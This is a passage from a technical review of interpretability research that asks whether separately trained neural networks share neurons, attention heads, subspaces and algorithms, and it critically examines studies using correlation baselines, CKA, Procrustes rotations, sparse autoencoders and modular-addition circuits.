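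Only 1.27% of the neurons in GPT2-medium (1,253 of 98,304) passed the test, compared with 4.16% in the smaller GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Gurnee and colleagues saw this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does.

The neurons that passed were often easy to interpret. Many responded to a single word, and one responded when the previous token contained a comma. For 18 of the 26 letters, the team found a universal neuron that responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it.

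A neuron with a close match in one of the models trained from other seeds usually had one in all of them. For universal neurons, the best match in the most similar model scored on average only 0.105 higher than the best match in the least similar one.

The other 95% to 99% of neurons may still carry the same information in each network. As in the toy networks of Longon and colleagues, the layers may mix the same features differently. If so, a neuron devoted to one feature should be easier to match. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) tested this prediction on four image networks and found that more selective neurons tended to have closer counterparts in every pair it compared. The pattern was weaker across three language models.

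### Does the share fall in larger models?

The drop from GPT2-small to GPT2-medium suggests that larger models share a smaller fraction of their neurons. Gurnee and colleagues considered this possibility but did not settle whether it was true.

The baseline could itself produce such a drop, because it is the highest correlation found among all the mixtures, and a larger model has more mixtures to choose from. Suppose one neuron in a small model and another in a large model each correlate at 0.90 with their partners. If the baseline is 0.38 in the small model and 0.42 in the large one, the first neuron has an excess of 0.52 and counts as universal, while the second has an excess of 0.48 and doesn't count, although its match is just as good.

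*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in centred kernel alignment, a similarity score for whole layers. One earlier study took the highest score over all pairs of layers and corrected it for the scores that randomly paired inputs produce. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this correction turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the trend in language models kept its sign. Their argument supports the worry about GPT-2 only by analogy, because it isn't about neurons or rotated baselines.

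The number of candidate neurons can't fully explain the GPT-2 results either. GPT2-small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, but the share of universal neurons is more than three times as high in GPT2-small.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) also found that the share of matched neurons falls as models grow, though it used no rotated baseline. It compared language models from different families, with up to about 30 billion parameters, and counted pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50, so the matched share in the largest would be 14% to 31% of the share in the smallest. Untrained networks had few matches and no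 such trend. Shuffling one model's activations, so that the inputs no longer lined up between models, also removed the trend.

This makes it less likely that the drop comes only from the rotated baseline. But these models differ in architecture and data as well as seed, so we can't infer from this result how quickly the share would fall between two seeds of the same large model.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to a shortage of neurons. If a network has more features to represent than neurons, only the most useful features get their own neuron, and the rest share neurons in ways that vary from run to run. In their mathematical model, the usefulness of the r-th most useful feature falls as r^(−β), with β above 1, and the number of features with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

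The shared neurons can be very selective. One in Pythia-6.9B distinguished JavaScript from other programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall). A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model family scored 0.09.

### Attention heads

Attention heads are easier to compare than neurons. For each token in a text, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and these weights add up to 1. The weights form a table whose rows and columns stand for tokens, so researchers can compare tables from two networks without fitting an alignment map.

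Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters. They used 50 seeds for each configuration except the two with 12 layers, which had five each. They compared each head's table in one run with the table of every head in the same layer of another run, using cosine similarity averaged over 100 prompts, and kept the best match. A head's *stability* is the average of these best-match similarities over all the other runs.

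In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8-layer and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing heads to match heads in other layers raised the scores slightly but didn't change the pattern. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, though matches for middle-layer heads were more spread across neighbouring layers.

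It is still unclear why the middle layers are least stable. Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer, and that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In models with at least four layers, the correlation between query weights and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, but each correlation was calculated from at most 12 layers. Stability also fell sharply as prompts got longer.

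The measure may account for part of this pattern. It uses the best match rule, so in a layer where all eight heads behave alike, every head has a close match even if none has a unique counterpart. There are fewer good matches in a layer where the heads behave differently.

Prompt length also changes the score unrelated heads would get. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the preceding one, with the first token attending to itself in both. The two heads agree only on the first two tokens, so their cosine similarity is 2 divided by the length of the prompt. That is 0.4 for five tokens but 0.04 for fifty. A stability of 0.70 would be easier to interpret if we knew what unrelated heads score on the same prompts.

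The choice of optimizer also affects stability. Bali and colleagues trained every architecture with both Adam and AdamW, which adds weight decay, a separate step that slightly shrinks the weights at each update. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward layers. It made little difference in the 2-layer and 4-layer models with feed-forward layers. The models' prediction error hardly changed.

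AdamW also kept the heads' outputs smaller, which fits the idea that growing weights make heads less stable. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the team didn't vary the strength of the weight decay. Still, two training recipes can produce equally good language models whose heads differ in how well they transfer to a new seed.

The team then ablated heads one at a time in a single run of each configuration. In later layers, ablating the less stable heads tended to hurt prediction more, though the correlations were small and noisy. If this result holds, some of the heads that are hardest to match across runs may also be among the most important to explain.

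### Heads that attend to the previous token

The stability score covers all heads at once, whereas Trott followed one simple kind, heads that attend from each token to the one before it. He scored each head by the average attention weight it gave to the preceding token on English stories. He tested nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), and each model at 16 points in its training. His curves show the highest score of any head at each point, so they may not follow the same head throughout.

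In models of all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Curves from two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for different sizes. Any two curves that start low and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly, so the shared timing is more informative than the high correlation. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks.

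Their location varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads tended to appear in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A researcher who found the head in layer 3 of one model and ablated only layer 3 in another might miss it and conclude that the circuit was absent. The findings about position also changed when Trott defined the head differently, dividing attention to the previous token by attention to the token itself, while the findings about timing stayed essentially the same.

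### What counts as the same neuron?

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled cut-off for calling a neuron universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) show in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* how much the choice of cut-off matters. They applied the same kind of rotated baseline to five seeds of GPT2-small, using 5 million tokens. The results below are from 300,000 training steps, three-quarters of the way through training.

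| Minimum excess correlation | Share of neurons counted as universal |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.33% |
| 0.5 | 5.71% |
| 0.6 | 2.41% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the share of neurons that pass by almost a factor of five. Even at the same cut-off of 0.5, Nandan and colleagues found a share of 5.71%, while Gurnee and colleagues found 4.16% in GPT2-small. The two studies used different amounts of text. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged each neuron's excess correlation across models, while Nandan and colleagues counted each pair of models separately. If a neuron's excess correlation is 0.7 with one model and 0.4 with each of three others, its average is 0.475, so it fails the test of Gurnee and colleagues but passes in one of the four comparisons that Nandan and colleagues would count.

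Universality is stable within a run, since more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. Nandan and colleagues also report that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting all the others to zero. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT2-small barely needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe without a replication. Even if the result is right, it shows only that universal neurons matter in their own network, not that their counterparts in other networks do the same job.

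As the example of policies A and C showed, correlated activity can't establish that two neurons do the same job. Researchers could test this with Trott's knock-out method by ablating a neuron in one network and its partner in another, then comparing the effects. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on neurons only within individual models, and Nandan and colleagues removed whole groups, so neither team made that comparison. The 1% to 5% figure is therefore the share of neurons that respond alike at one chosen cut-off, and the share that do the same job could be higher or lower.

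## Do separately trained networks share directions and subspaces?

Few neurons in a language model have a close counterpart in a model trained from another seed. The two models may still share directions, because different sets of neurons can combine to produce the same direction. Researchers look for shared directions with measures that ignore how a layer divides its activity among neurons. These measures differ in what else they ignore, so the same pair of networks can score near 0 on one and near 1 on another.

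### Comparing directions and subspaces in fixed coordinates

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions u and v:

cos θ = (u·v) / (‖u‖‖v‖).

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if their directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, whatever the vectors' lengths. In a space of many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosines average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.125 for the robot's 64 neurons and 0.044 for a stream of 512 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be weak evidence of a shared direction in the robot, but would be unlikely to occur by chance in the larger network.

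*Principal angles* do the same for subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used. If the columns of U form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of V form one for the other, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

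Suppose two robot policies each represent obstacles in a plane, with one direction for whether there is an obstacle and another for which side it is on. If the planes share one line and are tilted 60 degrees apart around it, the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. If both angles were 0, the planes would coincide, but this would not show that the policies represent obstacles in the same way. Principal angles don't depend on which directions each policy uses within its plane, so the direction one policy uses for "obstacle" could be the one the other uses for "left or right".

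Large subspaces also overlap by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average k/d, which is 0.5 for 32-dimensional subspaces of the robot's 64-dimensional space.

Rotating only one network's coordinates changes both the cosines between directions and the principal angles between subspaces. These measures suit policies that share coordinates, such as two fine-tuned copies of one model. For networks trained from different seeds, they mostly reflect the arbitrary choice of axes.

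### Measures that ignore rotation

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of squared entries. Shi and colleagues note that this number depends only on the distances between inputs in each layer, up to an overall rescaling. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a layer, reordering its neurons or doubling all of its activations leaves the distances in proportion, so CKA stays the same. Stretching some directions more than others changes it.

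CKA gives most weight to the signals that vary most. Suppose both robot policies represent speed with a variance of 10, and each has one other signal with a variance of 1. In one policy this second signal marks obstacles, and in the other it marks something unrelated. CKA is then 100/101, or about 0.99, although only one policy represents obstacles.

CKA also rises by chance when there are few inputs. Two layers of 512 neurons containing only unrelated noise have a CKA of about 0.5 on 512 inputs and about 0.01 on 50,000. Shi and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling one model's inputs, so they no longer match the other's, and recomputing the score.

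The *Procrustes fit* translates a direction from one network to another, which CKA can't do. It finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖. The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the solution directly as R = UVᵀ. A source direction v, written as a row, becomes vR in the target.

An affine map, Y ≈ XW + b, is more flexible because W may be any matrix. It can stretch some directions, shrink others and discard the rest.

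| Measure | What it ignores |
|---|---|
| Cosine | The lengths of the two vectors |
| Principal angles | The choice of directions within each subspace |
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, reordering, shifts and overall scale |
| Procrustes error, after centring and scaling | The same as CKA |
| Error of an affine fit | Any invertible linear change of the source's coordinates, and shifts |

Two training runs need not differ by only a rotation. A linear autoencoder, for example, compresses its input x with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix D. Replacing E with ME and D with DM⁻¹ gives the same output for any invertible M, including one that stretches the hidden layer. Shi and colleagues prove that the training procedure then determines whether distances agree across runs. Their tests on networks that violate the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions, so the theorem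 does not reliably predict what trained transformers do.

### How a flexible map can create agreement

If we record 64 neurons on 64 observations, a linear map can usually reproduce any target activity exactly, even random numbers, because it has 64 free weights for each target neuron and only 64 values to match. A rotation has about half as many free parameters and can't stretch anything, but it can also fit chance patterns when there are few observations. With a single observation, any vector can be rotated onto any other of the same length.

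The map should be fitted on some inputs and scored on others, because a map that fits only chance patterns will score poorly on new inputs. For a robot, the held-out observations should come from separate drives, since consecutive camera frames from the same drive are almost identical.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, used 4,000 training examples to fit an affine map from the final hidden states of one language model to those of another, quite different one. They tested the map on new prompts by passing the first model's mapped states to the second model's output weights, which turn a hidden state into scores for the next token.

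On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70% correctly and Llama3-8B 58%. Accuracy was 68% when Qwen's states were read through Llama's output weights, and 48% when Llama's states were read through Qwen's. Accuracy depended mainly on the model that supplied the states. Some pairs of models combined this way could also write coherent text, especially when their tokenizers split text similarly.

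The maps worked only in the last one or two layers and failed almost completely in early and middle ones. We should expect them to work at the end, because a model's token scores are its final state h multiplied by its output weights W. If two models with the same vocabulary give the same scores, then W₁h₁ = W₂h₂, and because there are far more tokens than dimensions, we can normally solve for h₁ as a linear function of h₂. The final states are then linearly related even if the models computed them differently. Gorbett and Jana accordingly interpret their result as a property of the output space, not as evidence of shared reasoning.

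### One rotation between seeds

In a May 2026 study, McCann compared much more similar networks, which differed only in seed, and claimed that a single rotation translates between them at every depth. The study covers the nine Pythia-70m language models and the 104,000-parameter bracket-reading transformers described earlier, as well as a second group of five small transformers that share no trained weights.

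The main test uses a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder extracts features from a network's activations, and its decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per active feature. McCann trained an autoencoder on one network, applied it to another network's activations and measured the *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always predicting the mean scores 0, and a reconstruction with the right size but an unrelated direction scores about −1.

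McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation between the two networks, rotated the second network's activations and applied the same autoencoder again.

| | Small, shared input and output weights | Small, nothing shared | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at every internal site | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
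| Distance of R from the identity, ‖R − I‖ | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected for a random rotation, √(2d) | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

In the small transformers with shared weights, the rotation brought the score to within 0.025 of what the autoencoder achieved on its own network. The rotation recovered less of the score in Pythia, where it worked best in the middle layers and worst before the first block.

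McCann reports no score on inputs left out of the fit, but overfitting is probably a minor problem because the Pythia recordings cover 65,536 tokens in only 512 dimensions. The failure without rotation is also clear, so an autoencoder, or any other tool that reads fixed directions, can't be moved unchanged from one of these networks to another.

### Is the rotation random?

McCann also claims that the rotations look like uniform draws from all possible rotations. The first piece of evidence is the distance from the identity, which obeys

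‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

The trace, tr(R), is the sum of the cosines between each axis and its rotated image. For a random rotation it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the distance is almost exactly √(2d). In Pythia, the middle 80% of distances ran from 31.94 to 32.03, which corresponds to traces between about 2 and −1, as expected for a random rotation.

The small transformers fit the claim less well than the distances suggest. McCann says that those sharing no weights match the prediction to within 5%, but their distance of 10.80 corresponds to a trace of 5.7, more than five standard deviations from the random value. In the group with shared weights, the traces run from about 7 to 20. McCann attributes the shorter distances in that group to the shared weights, which hold some directions in place. In the group without shared weights, the cause may be the fixed signals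 for position in the string that every network receives.

For Pythia, McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the rotations with those of random rotations and found no detectable difference. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a completely regular reordering of the coordinates can have similar properties. For example, moving every coordinate one place along and the last to the front gives a matrix whose distance from the identity is exactly √(2d) and whose eigenvalues are spread evenly around the unit circle, as a random rotation's are on average. McCann rules out this kind of case with a separate check, in which the nearest reordering was at a distance of 29.6 from the fitted rotation, only slightly nearer than the identity.

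Fitting R may add some randomness. Directions along which activity barely varies have little effect on the fitting error, so noise largely determines where R maps them. A random relation between seeds would not be very surprising in any case. The more interesting claim is that the networks differ only by a rotation, and the evidence for that is weaker.

### What does a good reconstruction prove?

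McCann also gave the autoencoder random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the small transformer's activations. It reconstructed this noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post about the study, McCann uses this figure to show how badly unrotated transfer fails. The figure also weakens the evidence from rotated transfer, because the noise contains no task features, such as brackets or depths, yet the autoencoder reconstructs it almost as well as another network's rotated activations. A rotation that only lined up the directions of greatest variance could therefore restore most of the explained variance, even if the networks had not learned the same features.

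A better test is whether features respond to the same inputs. McCann gave two networks the same text, ran one autoencoder on both, and correlated each feature's strength in the first network with its strength in the second.

| Average correlation per site | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers, shared weights | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Pythia-70m | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

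The rotation helps a great deal. Shuffled or unrelated activity would not produce correlations this large across so many tokens, but the correlations are still well below 1. In Pythia, between 15% and 51% of features, depending on the site, reached a correlation of 0.5 after rotation. So many of the features the autoencoder finds in one network have no close equivalent at the rotated position in the other.

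If one network were a rotated copy of the other, ablating corresponding components would also have the same effect in both. McCann replaced the output of each of ten components in the small transformers with its average and compared the resulting damage between networks. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, although three of the four pairs gave nearly identical outputs. With only ten components the correlations are imprecise, and pairing the attention heads wrongly would lower them, but they are still evidence against the networks being rotated copies of each other.

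The weights did not match after alignment either, but this may be a failure of the search. McCann looked for a rotation that aligned both weights and activations by minimising a weighted sum of the two errors. Adding the activation error to the sum made both the weights and the activations match less well. The Procrustes formula directly gives the best match for activations, so a search that ends far from it has not found the best solution. In the sum as McCann writes it, two of the five settings also give the weight error a negative coefficient, which rewards a worse match between the weights.

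### A puzzle about decoder directions

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model and compared the decoder directions without rotating them. At the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the best cosines averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders are similar between seeds but the encoders are not.

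That seems geometrically impossible if the streams differ by a random rotation. A decoder has to reconstruct its own network's activations, so if the activations rotate, its directions must rotate with them. Each autoencoder has about 4,096 features, and a given direction's closest match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16.

The agreement is higher than one would expect between autoencoders trained on the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained from different seeds on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that only 20% of decoder directions could each be fit by a single direction from the other seed's autoencoder.

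McCann's high cosines could have come from the autoencoders' starting weights. If all the autoencoders began from the same random numbers, decoder directions that moved little during training would match regardless of what the language models had learned. Retraining the autoencoders from different seeds would settle this. Until someone does so, the high cosines are not good evidence that the models share features. They also don't refute the rotation, which comes from the activations rather than the decoders.

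### Inverted or just misdirected?

If the 512-dimensional residual streams of two networks trained from different seeds differed by a random rotation, a steering vector in one would be almost perpendicular to its counterpart in the other. About 95% of the cosines between such pairs would lie between −0.09 and 0.09, half of them positive and half negative. A sentiment vector moved unchanged from one network to the other should therefore have almost no systematic effect on sentiment. Reversing the effect would require a strongly negative cosine, which a random rotation practically never produces.

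McCann nevertheless describes all three Pythia vectors as inverted, and the LessWrong post describes steering "the opposite way". "Inverted" here means only that the vectors changed the other models' outputs more than their own model's. The change was measured with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and so can't show a reversal. There is no example of a reversal in the small transformers either.

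It is still odd that a misdirected vector does more damage than a correctly aimed one. Perhaps the vector follows a direction along which its own network's activity normally varies, so the later layers can handle the change. In another network, activity may vary very little along that direction, so the same vector would push it far outside its usual range. This could be tested by adding random vectors of equal length to both networks. If they were about as disruptive as the steering vectors from the other network, misdirection would explain the whole effect.

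McCann advises researchers to rotate a steering vector with R before using it in another model. This would be the most direct test of subspace transfer, because it would show whether the rotated direction controls the same variable there. McCann reports no results for rotated vectors and only predicts that they will work. McCann also invites scrutiny of the claim that the rotations are random, but no reply or independent replication appears to have been published.

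### Similar accuracy, different representations

Rotation does not change CKA, so if separately trained networks differed only by a rotation, their CKA would be 1. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (September 2026), Mutlu found lower values even between networks that began with identical weights. The study compared small image classifiers that learned handwritten digits in different orders.

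One network in each pair trained on digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while its partner trained in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence, for up to 10,000 updates. Mutlu counted a pair as matched in performance once both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard.

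The *representation-history score* measures how far their internal activity still differed:

H = 1 − (CKA in the second convolutional layer + CKA in the fully connected layer) / 2.

A score of 0 means that both layers arrange the test images identically, apart from the changes that CKA ignores. The matched pairs averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. Their average CKA was therefore about 0.86. The layers were largely alike but didn't become identical, so the title's "without representational convergence" is rather strong.

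More training didn't remove the difference. In a separate run with five pairs of networks, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates on all ten digits and 0.190 after 50,000, though five pairs are too few to show that it was growing. The effect also doesn't depend on learning different digits at different times. The score was 0.162 in another experiment, in which both networks saw all ten digits throughout but one learned upright images first and the other learned rotated images first.

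Mutlu also trained new linear classifiers on the frozen activity of the fully connected layer. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers for the two training orders differed in accuracy by 0.09 percentage points on average. The layers contained practically the same information about the digits, arranged somewhat differently.

Behaviour had not fully converged either. After 10,000 updates, the two groups averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy, so their error rates added up to 2.9%. Matched networks disagreed on 2.7% of test images. Two networks can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so matched networks must rarely have made the same error. Part of the difference in representation may therefore go with a difference in behaviour that the accuracy figures don't show.

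It is also unclear how much of the score is due to training order. Mutlu doesn't report a score for two networks that learned the digits in the same order but received the images in a different sequence. If such a pair also scored around 0.14, the difference would come from training noise rather than a lasting effect of the early tasks. Either way, the result shows that two networks can start in the same coordinates, reach almost the same accuracy and still differ in ways no rotation can undo.

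### Shared as it stands, or shared after alignment

If two policies share a subspace in fixed coordinates, the engineer's obstacle monitor can keep computing v·h after retraining, without recordings from the source policy or a map between the two policies' activations. She can quickly test whether the monitor still works by checking that v·h rises when a box blocks the path.

If they share it only after alignment, she has to run both policies on the same observations, fit R and compute (vR)·h instead. She has to repeat this for every new policy, since a rotation fitted between A and B doesn't work for C. She also learns less about the policies. Their activity has a similar shape, but she can't tell which direction in the target carries the obstacle signal until she fits a map, and the answer may depend on the kind of map. For example, if an affine map works but a rotation doesn't, the target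 may contain the signal at a very different strength.

A good fit for the whole layer doesn't guarantee a good translation of v. Obstacles may account for a tiny share of the layer's variance, as in the CKA example, so a rotation that fits speed and position perfectly could still map v to an irrelevant direction. The engineer should therefore test vR on new drives. Running the same test with v unchanged would show whether she needed the map.

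## Can the same function survive when the parts differ?

Neither matched neurons nor a well-fitted rotation can show that corresponding parts of two policies do the same job. Only interventions can test that.

### Three tests of functional transfer

The simplest test is *matched ablation*, which applies Trott's knock-out test to both the circuit and its supposed counterpart. The two ablated policies should fail in the same situations, not just equally often. If both hit 30% of boxes after the ablation, but one hits boxes on its left and the other hits low boxes, the ablated parts had different jobs. Even a close match leaves some doubt, because ablation shows only that a part is necessary. A robot would hit every box if it lost its obstacle detector, but it would also do so if it lost the part that turns its wheels.

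*Cross-network patching* tests which signal a part carries. As described earlier, the researcher translates the source's activity in front of a box, h_A, into the target's coordinates and checks whether the target swerves in an empty corridor. Translating the whole layer would also bring over speed, position and everything else, so it is better to replace the obstacle signal alone. Let v be the source's obstacle direction, scaled to length one, and let v′ be its image under a rotation fitted to the centred activations. The target's activity h_B then becomes

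h_B + (v·h_A − v′·h_B)v′.

The term in brackets is the difference between the source's reading and the target's, so the patch changes only the component along v′. As a control, the researcher can patch in the source's activity from an empty corridor, which should have no effect.

*Stitching* joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained connection, the stitcher. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, write the stitched network as g₂(s(f₁(x))), where f₁ is the first part of network 1, g₂ is the last part of network 2 and s is the stitcher. They measure its success by the excess error

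min_s R(g₂∘s∘f₁) − min R(h₂),

where R is the expected error on new inputs and h₂ ranges over complete networks of the second kind. An excess near zero means that the later layers of network 2 can work from the early layers of network 1.

Stitching can succeed more easily than patching. Researchers usually fit the map for patching to reproduce the target's activations, but they train a stitcher on the task, so it can learn to do part of the task itself. In the extreme case, the stitch comes just before the output. If g₂ and s each only multiply by a matrix, together they are equivalent to a single matrix. The stitched network is then a new linear classifier trained on network 1, and its success is not evidence about network 2. With more layers after the stitch, success is stronger evidence, but it still shows only that network 2 can use the information, not that network 1 processes it in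 the same way. Researchers have also stitched control policies and transplanted attention heads between language models fine-tuned from one base.

### Adding on a circle

These tests are easier to judge when we can read the algorithm from the weights. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to n − 1 and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by n. On a clock, n is 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

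Trained networks solve the task with waves. For a whole number f, the frequency, a network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then corresponds to adding two angles. The network's score for each candidate answer c includes the term

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies that found this circular arrangement.

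One frequency is enough in principle but leaves little room for error. With n = 59 and f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.994. Frequency 17 has the same problem with answers 7 away, because seven steps of 17 make 119, which is one more than two full turns of 59. If the network adds the two waves, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer 1.73. Each wave widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong answers that the other wave scores almost as high.

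McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that when a network's frequencies are random, a number proportional to the logarithm of n is enough for a clear margin. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, the table that turns each number into a vector, learn all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful.

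### Different seeds, different frequencies

Arithmetic modulo 59 has 29 distinct frequencies, so a network that uses five of them has 118,755 possible sets. Two random sets of five share fewer than one frequency on average. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained small transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 59, using 32 seeds for each task, and compared how strongly each frequency appeared in their embeddings by taking the cosine between their power spectra. The cosine averaged 0.18 to 0.20, and no two seeds reached 0.9.

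The alignment maps described so far fail when two networks use different frequencies. Suppose network A uses only frequency 17 and network B only frequency 21. Over the numbers 0 to 58, waves of different frequencies have zero correlation, so the best affine map from A's embeddings to B's predicts B's average embedding for every number. CKA between the embeddings is 0, and both linear stitching and patching through a linear map would fail. Yet reading the weights would show that both networks add angles on a circle.

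Renaming each number a in A as −2a in B makes their positions on the two circles match, because 21 × (−2) = −42, which is 17 modulo 59. For example, 10 in A has the same angle as 39 in B. The renaming also preserves addition, since −2(a + b) = −2a + (−2b). McCracken and colleagues use the same kind of renaming to give every neuron a frequency of 1, after which neurons from different architectures look alike. However, renaming works for only one frequency at a time. Two networks with five frequencies each would need a single renaming that matched all five, and most pairs of frequency sets have no such renaming.

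### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is one case of a more general task, combining two elements of a mathematical group. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one three-step algorithm for all such groups. The network looks up a matrix ρ(a) for the first element and ρ(b) for the second, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, is largest when c = ab. In modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by 2πfa/n, where n is the modulus, so the frequency f determines which matrices the network uses.

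They examined in detail one network that had learned to combine the 120 ways of reordering five objects, using two sets of matrices. The "sign" set records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, while the "standard" set consists of 4 × 4 matrices that distinguish all 120. Removing the standard matrix for the combined reordering, ρ(ab), from the hidden layer raised the loss (the prediction error used in training) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among the 120 answers. Yet this component accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons concerned. Removing the directions for the two original reorderings, ρ(a) and ρ(b), made no difference, though they accounted for far more of the variance. Activity that the network doesn't use would have dominated a similarity score such as CKA.

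Across 50 seeds, the networks most often learned the sign and standard sets, but some learned others, and the number of sets also varied. Chughtai and colleagues then applied a form of matched ablation to seven groups with four seeds each, removing from each network the matrices it had learned. The loss rose sharply in all seven groups. Keeping only those matrices usually preserved performance, but in transformers that added modulo 118, it raised the average loss from below 0.000001 to 0.255, so the proposed algorithm doesn't account for everything these networks do.

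In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on reorderings of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's input from each reordering took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to *cosets*, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, all reorderings that move the object in place 1 to place 3 form a coset.

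One of their examples can be described as two shuffles in a row. The object in place 1 ends up in place 5 if the first shuffle moves it to the same place from which the second shuffle moves an object to place 5. A neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on where the first shuffle sends the object, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on which place the second shuffle moves to place 5. These inputs sum to zero exactly when the two places are the same. Because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. If both neurons output zero, the object has reached place 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, identify the whole reordering.

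McCracken and colleagues say that this work refuted the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. But the ablations alone can't decide between the two accounts. Any quantity that depends only on where a reordering sends one object is a constant plus a combination of entries from the standard matrices, so the coset account also predicts that neurons will fall within the standard set and that removing the standard ρ(ab) will ruin the network. The better evidence for cosets is the small number of distinct values, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. The two accounts may describe the same networks at different levels, with the matrix account identifying the subspace that matters and the coset account describing how neurons fill it.

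### How abstract is "the same algorithm"?

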